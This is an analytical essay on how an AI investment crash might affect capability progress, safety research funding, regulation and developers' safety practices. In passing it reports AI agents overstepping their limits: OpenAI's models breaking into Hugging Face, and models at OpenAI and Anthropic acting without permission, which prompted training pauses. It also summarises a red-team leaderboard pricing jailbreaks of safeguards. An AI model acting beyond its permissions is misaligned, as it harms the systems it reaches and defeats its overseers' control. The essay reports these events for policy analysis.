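Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to study this question. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thinks AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

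In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much research labour this would take. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The argument runs as follows:

1. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must have improved two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
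3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from AI. If that figure is right, AI has already provided more extra labour than would be needed to offset one year of halved compute growth. It would have to provide a similar increase every following year to keep offsetting the slowdown.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that Anthropic's progress sped up although compute growth did not. This counts against the view that progress can go only as fast as the scarcest input allows. Davidson still thinks a compute shortage could limit research later, partly because some algorithms may only work, or only become visible, in very large training runs.

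Some doubt that AI caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to explain that doubling, and Anthropic's later acceleration could be the same gain arriving late. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time developers adopted reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but outsiders can't check how well that evidence separates the two explanations. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early test results suggesting that AI can't yet automate AI R&D, although it could still speed up researchers a great deal.

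Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its own development. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), includes a finding headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says the company credited the model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in November that AI's improvement of itself was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their fast release. Both accounts could be true if AI helps with many steps while people still limit the speed of the whole process. Incentives may also explain the difference, since a safety report that found a large acceleration might oblige Google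 to add safeguards, while an executive interviewed about new products has a reason to sound impressive.

### What OpenAI's training data add

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, on OpenAI's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further improvement takes a larger multiple of compute, so steady compute growth would not produce this acceleration.

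That doesn't mean capability is growing seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

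The earlier period was therefore unusually slow for pretraining, and OpenAI may have caught up since. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. The timing fits this explanation, and a gain from catching up would not recur. Lorica reports that Pachocki nevertheless thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

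The data do weaken one assumption of the compute model, that capability grows at a constant rate. So does *METR Time Horizons*, which reports that the time horizons of models released in 2025 doubled about every three and a half months, twice as fast as the trend that Whitfill and colleagues used. But all of this happened while developers' compute was growing rapidly. Nobody has yet seen AI keep research going at full speed when compute stopped growing. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a developer with a fixed supply would have to divide it between running more of these systems and running their experiments.

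### When a cut in spending would take effect

Developers train this year's models on chips ordered a year or more ago, in data centres that took even longer to build. Suppose a company starts 2026 with 10 units of compute, and each order takes two years to arrive. It ordered 10 units in 2024 and 20 in 2025, and orders 40 in 2026. In 2027 investors lose confidence and the company halves its orders to 20. Its total compute still doubles in 2026, 2027 and 2028, reaching 80 units. Growth slows only in 2029, when the total rises by 25%.

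A fall in share prices may not reduce chip orders, since the hyperscalers can pay for them with money from their other businesses, though less easily than a year earlier. Spending had not started to fall by early December 2026, and a cut in 2027 would have its main effect around 2029.

This delay also makes it less likely that lower investment would start a downward spiral, in which weaker models earn less and attract even less investment. Models would keep improving for a couple of years after the cut, which might be long enough for revenue to recover and investors to return.

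Some orders could still be cancelled, though. A neocloud that has to borrow at 15% may abandon a half-finished data centre, which would make the slowdown start sooner. A single developer can also lose compute much sooner than the industry does. If it stopped paying for rented chips, its research would suffer within weeks, but another company could rent those chips.

### Cheap compute after a crash

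The owner of a finished data centre has already paid for the chips, so it will rent them out at any price above the running costs. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, or 68 cents an hour, and power and upkeep cost another 30 cents, so the owner needs 98 cents an hour to break even. If the owner goes bankrupt and someone buys the chip for $10,000 with four years of use left, the new owner can break even at 59 cents.

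A developer with the same budget could then rent two-thirds more compute. When compute quadruples every year, it grows by that much in about four and a half months. Cheap chips would therefore make up only once for a few months of lost growth, and after that somebody would have to pay for new chips.

Surviving companies with cash would benefit first. Google could buy whole data centres, and Anthropic could use its reserves to rent chips that failed companies no longer needed. New companies, with no contracts to pay off, could start with less money. They would still lack the frontier developers' unpublished methods, which matter more if algorithms drive much of the progress.

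Chinese developers would benefit less directly. US export rules restrict their purchases of the best chips, so they might have to rent surplus capacity in other countries where the rules allow it. But their funding depends less on American investors, and they would gain ground if American developers slowed down. If a Chinese developer were eight months behind and kept doubling its time horizon every seven months, while the leader slowed to doubling every 14, the gap would close in 16 months. The last part of the gap would probably take longer to close, because followers learn from the leader's products and would have less to copy as they caught up.

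### A ceiling set by revenue

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, raises the possibility that AI will earn too little for developers to keep paying for larger training runs, which would limit progress. The report considers it plausible that progress will slow or level off before 2030, but also that it will continue at its present rate or accelerate because AI speeds up research.

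Compute growth will have to slow at some point, even if investors stay enthusiastic, because the spending it requires rises too fast. If compute quadruples each year while chips provide 40% more computing per dollar annually, spending has to nearly triple each year. A developer that spends $20 billion a year on research compute would need about $1.3 trillion four years later, more than any company has ever earned in a year. A shortage of revenue would make compute growth slow sooner.

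AI progress can continue even if spending stops growing, because better chips would still increase a developer's compute by 40% a year on a flat budget. That is about a quarter of the old growth rate.

### How long the delay could be

The table uses the parameters from Whitfill and colleagues to show how many months time horizon would take to double, starting from seven months. The first column of results follows their model, and the other two drop its assumption that algorithms depend on compute.

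| Growth in compute | Algorithms slow down too | Algorithms keep their old rate | AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved (doubles each year) | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| A quarter (flat spending, better chips) | 28 | 11 | 6 |
| None | No progress | 14 | 7 |

If AI has doubled the rate of algorithmic progress and can sustain that rate, time horizon would grow about as fast as it did before 2025 even with no new compute. An investment pullback would then do little more than cancel the recent acceleration. Without this speedup from AI, flat spending would slow progress to between a quarter and two-thirds of its pre-2025 rate.

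A temporary downturn would delay AI capability much less than a permanent one. If compute grew at half its usual rate for two years and then recovered, and algorithmic progress slowed too, capability would end up about 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay would be six months if algorithmic progress kept its old rate, and four months if AI had doubled that rate. Even four months is far longer than the two or three days that the AI Futures Project expects from Anthropic's six-week training delay.

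Delays of several years are possible only if compute growth stays low for much of a decade and AI can't make up for the shortfall. That would require both the hyperscalers and the neoclouds to cut back. If only the neoclouds cut back, the delay is more likely to be a few months, starting around 2028 or 2029, because richer companies could take over many of their customers and some of their chips. If share prices fall but the hyperscalers keep ordering, there may be hardly any delay.

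## What a downturn would do to safety research and regulation

If a two-year downturn set AI capability back by four months to a year, safety researchers and governments would have that much longer to prepare. The delay would make AI safer only if they used it well. Anyone who hopes for a downturn on safety grounds is therefore relying on four premises:

1. Less investment slows AI capability.
2. Safety researchers keep their funding.
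3. Politicians keep paying attention to the dangers of AI.
4. Companies that run short of money don't become reckless.

A modest loss of funding could cancel the benefit of the extra time. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and safety research gets $1 billion a year, or $4 billion in all. A downturn delays dangerous AI by a year but cuts the funding by 20%. Researchers then get $800 million a year for five years, which is still $4 billion. In general, the cut that cancels the benefit is

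D / (T + D)

where T is the time until dangerous AI without the downturn and D is the delay. For a delay of four months, it is only about 8%.

This calculation undervalues time, because more money can't speed up everything. Researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next, and a new regulator takes years to recruit experts. Even so, a few extra months wouldn't make up for losing half the budget.

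### Who pays for safety research

Developers do a lot of safety research themselves, but most research outside the companies depends on a few rich donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each of the main ones will give this year. The largest are:

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune |
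| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, none of them AI companies or their staff |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Its own funds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz |

The list totals about $1.85 billion, though it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation provide about two-thirds of it. Coefficient's figure covers catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

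These donors pay for some of the most important checks on developers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in the non-profit Redwood Research to help investigate. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) that this kind of organisation clearly would not exist without philanthropy. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just as the need for it grew.

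That warning applies more to future donations than to present ones. Coefficient's money comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, has profits from outside AI, although its share price now depends partly on AI. The next wave of donations would come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion to give away. If they gave a tenth of it each year, 5% of those gifts would equal the total on Manifund's list.

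Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, worth roughly $110 billion at the November issue price. If the share price halved, so would the value of the donations. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders may prefer to support causes other than safety research, such as global health.

Donations need not fall as much as share prices, because donors give away only a small part of what they own. At the valuation OpenAI is seeking from investors, its foundation's quarter of the company would be worth about $310 billion, more than 1,000 times what the foundation is expected to spend on AI safety this year. The foundation could afford the same grants even if its stake lost 90% of its value, provided it could find buyers for its shares. If OpenAI went bankrupt, the stake might be worth nothing.

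Organisations that expand in expectation of more money are at greater risk. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and gives them grants, grew from six staff to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. Researchers could probably keep money they had already received. Grants from the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were clawed back after the exchange collapsed in 2022, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites the view that this would not happen to donations from shares that Anthropic's employees had earned legitimately.

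Governments provide some funding that is more independent of the industry. In the US, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on topics such as controlling AI systems and interpreting how they work. But some public schemes rely on the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among those backing a £27 million alignment fund run by Britain's AISI, and Nvidia has promised British safety researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. Berger adds that government institutes struggle to keep their staff.

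A severe crash could also reduce tax revenue. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) attributes more than 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025 to AI-related investment. It suggests that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and keep paying for AI research that companies drop. Safety researchers with access to that cloud might end up with more compute than before the crash.

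### Whether funding would shrink when it is least needed

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that a crash could hurt safety work even if it hardly changed when advanced AI arrived. AI shares would probably fall along with other risky investments, so donors might lose half their capital. People who had warned about AI could look like alarmists, and politicians would feel less urgency. Funding cuts and public hostility would lower morale, which could lead to quarrels within the field and more attacks in the media.

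Todd also offers some reassurance, arguing that holding AI shares works as a kind of insurance for people who want to fund safety. If AI progress is slow, the shares do badly and donors have less to give, but there is also more time. If progress is fast, the shares soar and donors can give more when the danger is greatest.

Holding AI shares as insurance works only if share prices and AI capability move together. In autumn 2026, investors sold AI shares while several measures suggested that AI progress was speeding up. A crash in 2027 could also lead to cuts for safety researchers that year, while capability might not slow until 2029. Donors who want to avoid this gap could sell some of their shares now and keep the money for later grants.

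### Whether a crash would discredit warnings

In *Bubble Politics* (2025), Leicht argued that a crash could be bad for AI policy because AI would keep improving. Investors have bet on futures that can't all happen, so some investments will fail even if AI becomes enormously important. For example, some data centres will make money only if a few countries run AI for the whole world, and others only if most countries insist on running their own. Leicht expected the leading developers to survive because they had already secured much of the funding for their next few years of compute.

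But politicians might not distinguish between a bad investment and a weak technology. Many experts on advanced AI earned their reputations by predicting unexpectedly fast progress, and after a crash, opponents could quote those predictions back at them. Leicht thought laws against catastrophic risks would suffer especially, because they depend on politicians believing that AI will become very powerful. He also expected populist attacks on AI to become more attractive. In October 2025, Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* argued that a crash would make it harder to prepare for AI's worst risks, and that economic alarm was already drawing attention away from warnings about them.

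History gives some reason to expect that a crash would lead to new regulation. Banner (1997), in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, looked at 300 years of evidence and concluded that crashes do. However, his evidence concerns financial markets, where people who have lost money demand protection from losing it again. The same pressure after an AI crash might produce rules about debt and accounting but not about dangerous models. None of Ramzanali's eight main proposals for Congress is specifically about testing models for dangerous abilities.

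Laws written in a crisis also tend to fall short of their aims. Ramzanali points out that Congress wrote the Dodd-Frank Act quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the largest US banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis. He therefore wants Congress to plan its response to an AI crash in advance.

In November 2026, AI shares fell just as strong AI legislation became more likely. Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November. Two days later, technology shares lost more than $2 trillion. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the fall to fear that the new Congress and the states would restrict AI and data centres.

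In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires tests and official approval for the most powerful models. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, which Hashim thinks is possible but far from certain.

Politicians' interest did not disappear after share prices fell. On 1 December, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that voters had backed safeguards on AI and that her party should not wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). But Trahan had already co-written a bill on advanced AI, so we expect her to stay committed longer than most politicians.

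These events don't refute Leicht, because fear of regulation caused much of the fall on 5 November. He worried about a crash that made AI itself look like a failure. AI would have been hard to call a failure in the autumn of 2026, when it was solving famous mathematical problems. A better test of his argument would be a year of disappointing models and falling revenue, followed by a vote in Congress on mandatory testing.

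The election also fits part of his prediction, since much of the anger was about data centres' use of electricity and water. Voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict them. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, though more people named other issues, such as the cost of living. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a data centre without doing anything about dangerous models.

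A second crash in early 2027 could come at a bad time for AI legislation. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* puts the best opportunity to pass it between the midterms and the next primaries. If the economy were shrinking by then, companies could argue that new rules would eliminate jobs and reduce pensions.

### What safety advocates should do

Leicht advises people to keep quiet for a while if their predictions seem to have failed, and to return when the debate picks up again. He thinks they would only remind politicians of what they used to say if they insisted they were technically right.

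Remmelt Ellen (2025) argues in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* that AI companies would lose money and political influence in a crash, giving their opponents an opportunity to press for enforceable restrictions. Ellen thinks the AI safety community is badly placed to do this because it has worked closely with the companies and has neglected communities that AI has already harmed. He therefore wants donors to fund a movement outside AI safety before a crash.

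In *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, Stuart Armstrong (2025) expects safety researchers to lose funding and status. He advises them to work with people who study AI's present harms, use cases such as chatbots manipulating their users to explain the larger danger, and criticise companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. He reasons that a bubble would mean today's kind of AI does not lead to human-level AI, which would leave more time for safety research. The progress of 2026 has made it harder to believe that today's kind of AI will fall short of human level.

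The best advice depends on what causes the crash. If voters' anger causes it, Ellen's plan makes more sense than silence, because politicians are already listening. If disappointing models cause it, Armstrong's examples of present harm would be more persuasive than forecasts that people no longer believe.

### What happens to a failing developer

A developer that loses its investors may survive by shrinking. Ellen accepts that it could stop expensive training, rent cheap compute left over from the boom and keep selling its existing models until investors returned. This would slow capability progress, but the developer would still need revenue. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* predicts that a crash would make companies look harder for ways to exploit their users, as companies did after the dot-com crash. If shrinking weren't enough, a larger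 company might buy the developer, the government might rescue it, or it might have to auction its assets in bankruptcy.

A larger company could buy the developer or hire its researchers. One commenter on Armstrong's essay expects survivors such as Google to choose from failed rivals' staff and half-built data centres. Google would probably apply its own safety framework to anything it bought, but it would not be obliged to keep the seller's voluntary promises, and Anthropic's trust would not elect Google's directors. On the other hand, there would be one fewer competitor. In the 2013 race model that Armstrong co-wrote, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 50% when rivalry is strong and nobody knows how capable any team is. The real benefit would be smaller if the buyer used its new staff and chips to develop AI faster.

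The government could rescue a developer and demand safety measures in return, such as outside testing or a right to stop releases. A developer with no other source of money would find it hard to refuse. Ramzanali opposes bailouts, but says that if the government does give companies financial help, the public should get something for it, such as shares.

A government that rescued a developer might make other demands too. Anthropic has refused to allow some military uses of its models, and a government whose money it needed to survive could force it to allow them. As a shareholder, the government would also gain from higher sales, which could make it a less strict regulator. And if developers expected a rescue, they would have less reason to avoid risks.

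A bidder at a bankruptcy auction could buy the developer's models and data, as one did with Character.AI's platform. A bankruptcy sale is meant to raise money for creditors, so the winner may not be the most careful bidder. The buyer would get the models' weights (the numbers that determine how they behave), but not necessarily the people who knew the models' faults or the systems that monitored them. The buyer could also save money by dropping safeguards, such as the close monitoring of training that OpenAI does. The US government can block some sales to foreign buyers on security grounds, but this power wouldn't make an American buyer keep the safeguards.

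Unreleased models would be the most dangerous assets to sell in a bankruptcy. If employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are right that some of these models are difficult or impossible to control, a court could auction a model that its developer had considered too dangerous to release. A law could require the seller to delete such a model, or allow its sale only to a buyer that had passed a security inspection. Congress would have to pass that law before a bankruptcy, because creditors would object to losing one of the company's most valuable assets.

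## Whether developers with less money behave less safely

If a shortage of money makes AI developers careless, poorer developers should behave less safely than richer ones, and each should become less careful when its money runs short. Neither pattern is clear so far. OpenAI burns the most cash but does better than Google in two outside safety comparisons. The best-known cases of developers loosening their safety practices came when investors were eager to fund them.

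### How outsiders rate developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the widest comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. For the July edition, it collected evidence on nine developers using 37 indicators, including whether each company tests for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test its models and protects whistleblowers. It sorted the indicators into six areas and asked seven outside experts to grade each company in the areas they knew about, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). It averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66, which is a C+.

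The experts rely mostly on what companies publish or say in a survey, and the institute can't verify it. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and answering counts in a company's favour. A company that tests carefully but publishes little may therefore score badly. The experts also decide how much each indicator matters. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and before OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training.

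The table compares six developers. The institute did not rate Moonshot, a Chinese company.

| Developer | Finances in late 2026 | Index score | Signs of caution | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $250 billion to draw on | 2.66 | Delayed a training run | Dropped its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | Burning $45 billion a year, struggling to raise $20 billion | 2.28 | Slowed Astra and now monitors training closely | Reportedly cut testing to days in 2025 |
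| Google DeepMind | Parent earns large advertising profits | 2.01 | Added manipulation to its framework | Weakened its pause commitments; Gemini 3.1 Pro had weak safeguards |
| Meta | Earns large advertising profits | 1.32 | Published a more detailed framework | Weakened its pause commitments; discouraged criticism by former staff |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which recently made an operating profit | 0.65 | Publishes a framework | Its model produced sexual images of real people, including children |
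| Moonshot | Small revenue, preparing to list | Not rated | Removed hacking material from training | Released a model days after its safeguards failed a government test |

The ranking has little to do with how much money a developer has. The three rated developers with large profits from other businesses (Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba's cloud division) average 1.40, and the other six average 1.21. If we count xAI as having a rich parent, the order reverses, with 1.21 for the rich group and 1.32 for the rest. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have the two lowest scores, and both are far smaller than OpenAI. They may lack the staff for extensive safety work, which is a different problem from cutting that work under financial pressure.

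OpenAI even leads the index's section on risk assessment, the area closest to the testing that a company short of money might cut. The experts credited it with a broad set of tests and varied outside testers. However, OpenAI told the institute that the outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

OpenAI also did better than Google in a direct test of models' safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how a non-profit research group ran the same attacks on four models. The group estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a technique that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the group estimated that getting past them would cost more than $14,000. Google's Gemini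 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed for less than $300.

A lack of money can't explain Google's result. FAR.AI reports that defences already existed against every weakness it found, and although the strongest safeguards had taken their developers more than a year of steady investment, Google could have afforded that. The experiment covered one model from each company and only one kind of safety, so it doesn't show that Google is less careful overall.

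### Lapses at developers with rich parents

Google DeepMind and Meta have backed away from earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous, even though Google and Meta make profits from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI have also backed away from such commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

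The experts who graded the companies also could not tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of its executives. They criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company, which undermines its reasonable whistleblowing policy, and for a $375 million jury finding against it over children's safety. But Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of the index, after it published a fuller safety framework and offered rewards for finding catastrophic risks. It improved while heavy spending on data centres was shrinking the largest technology companies' free cash.

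xAI moved in the opposite direction. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth in the December 2025 index, but by July it had fallen to seventh, with an F. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also criticised xAI because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of real people, including children, on a large scale.

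Former employees blame Musk's beliefs. One said that Musk deliberately made Grok less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). Another called safety a "dead org" at xAI (Futurism, *Safety Last*). Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone’s job is safety*, 2026). In a lawsuit, the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok, shortly before he was due to present them to the company's leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Former employees may have grievances, but the outside ratings support their description of the company.

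*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of xAI's founding team had left by February. *The SpaceXAI Exodus* (Wayt) reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers left after SpaceX took over, including some the company dismissed. Losing that many people could weaken safety work even if nobody chose to cut it.

SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company in the third quarter of 2026, when its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That revenue is weak evidence of whether Grok makes money, because it includes rent from other AI developers. If Anthropic paid its full $1.25 billion a month throughout the quarter, it supplied about half of the total. The next edition of the index could show whether xAI behaves more carefully now that its parent's finances have improved. If xAI doesn't, Musk's beliefs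 will seem to explain its behavior better than a lack of money does.

### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

Moonshot has little money compared with its American rivals. Its annualized revenue reached about $300 million in June 2026, according to China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong* (2026). OpenAI takes in that much in less than three days. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May, and by September it planned to raise another $3 billion by listing in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

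In October, Moonshot deliberately made a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. The company publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download them, and it can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Moonshot had noticed that its models were getting better at breaking into software although nobody had trained them to. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in two stages of training and removed that material from both, but kept general programming tasks.

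*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It probably lost few sales by doing so, because the new model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of ordinary programming. But the simplest version of the safety erosion theory predicts that a company in Moonshot's position would have made no cuts.

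Moonshot had been less careful three months earlier. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from carrying out hacking tasks. Moonshot released the weights four days later, according to Forkast. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, as The Decoder reported, so releasing it added less danger than releasing an uncut K3.1 Pro would have. Moonshot may therefore have become more careful because its newer model was more dangerous.

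Moonshot also had other reasons to look responsible. A week before the October release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot must have started removing the training data before the proposal, though officials may have warned companies privately. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The company was also discussing deals for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host its models, and Kitson (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* that it hoped to go public in early 2027.

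### Whether safety changes follow the money

Comparing one company at different times avoids some of the differences between companies, such as their founders and locations. The table lists the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic alongside their finances at the time.

| Date | Finances at the time | Change in safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI had just announced a $40 billion funding round | Reports said OpenAI was giving testers days instead of months |
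| February 2026 | Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and was growing fast | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
| August 2026 | OpenAI was about to ask investors for $30 billion | OpenAI slowed Astra and began costly monitoring |
| November 2026 | OpenAI had raised less than half of that money | OpenAI let evaluators work inside the company, with less access than it had promised |
| November 2026 | Anthropic had just completed a record share sale | Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks |

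In both cases where a developer loosened its rules, money was easy to raise. Anthropic loosened its rules in February and accepted a delay in November. It was well funded both times, so its finances can't explain both decisions. The November share sale may still have made the delay easier to afford.

OpenAI's funding tightened in the autumn. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, cites a Wall Street Journal report of 2 November that the company had raised less than half of its $30 billion target. A month later, according to Dina, two investors thought OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it wanted.

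OpenAI tightened its safety practices more than it loosened them in those months. It kept its costly new monitoring and added to its written protections, but it gave outside testers little time with Astra. It reportedly broke up its preparedness team in July, before its funding trouble became public, though OpenAI denies the break-up. None of the changes reported since September is clearly a response to a lack of money.

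This is a weak test of what OpenAI would do if it were seriously short of money. Airlines' service was worst just before bankruptcy, and OpenAI is not that close to bankruptcy. OpenAI could also have cut its safety researchers' compute without outsiders noticing.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Competition best explains why both rich and poor developers weakened their commitments to pause. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said they could support a slowdown only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped too. If competition is the main cause, rich and poor developers should both loosen their rules when a rival catches up and find it easier to be careful when they are well ahead.

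Founders' beliefs could explain why xAI behaves so differently from Anthropic. To separate the effect of beliefs from that of money, we would need to see a company change its leader while its finances stayed the same, or keep its leader while its finances changed. xAI offers a version of the second test, because its finances are improving under Musk.

**Government pressure** probably explains some of the caution about hacking. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at the government's request. Anthropic and OpenAI also made the models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. But government pressure should mainly make companies more cautious about the dangers that officials worry about, such as hacking and weapons.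 OpenAI's monitoring covers misbehaviour more generally, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

**More dangerous models** most likely caused the pauses in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training that month after their models acted without permission, even though one company was losing billions of dollars a quarter and the other nearly covered its costs. If the danger led to the pauses, other developers will probably slow down when their models become similarly dangerous, whatever their finances.

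**Scrutiny before a listing** may have made OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot more careful in 2026, when all three were preparing to sell shares to the public. It did not have that effect on xAI, whose grade fell while SpaceX was planning a listing. Anthropic's training delay also came after its shares started trading, although a newly listed company still gets plenty of attention. This explanation will look weaker if Anthropic accepts a similar delay in late 2027, when that attention has faded.

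### How little a few companies can prove

Even if money had no effect on safety, the three richest of six developers would also be the three safest by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six.

The three developers with the richest parent companies came third, fourth and sixth out of nine in the index. If money had no bearing on safety, they would still do at least that well about 36% of the time, measured by the sum of their ranks. A comparison of so few companies could easily miss a moderate effect.

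The developers also hire each other's staff, copy each other's rules and respond to the same laws, so four companies weakening their commitments to pause should not be counted as four independent pieces of evidence.

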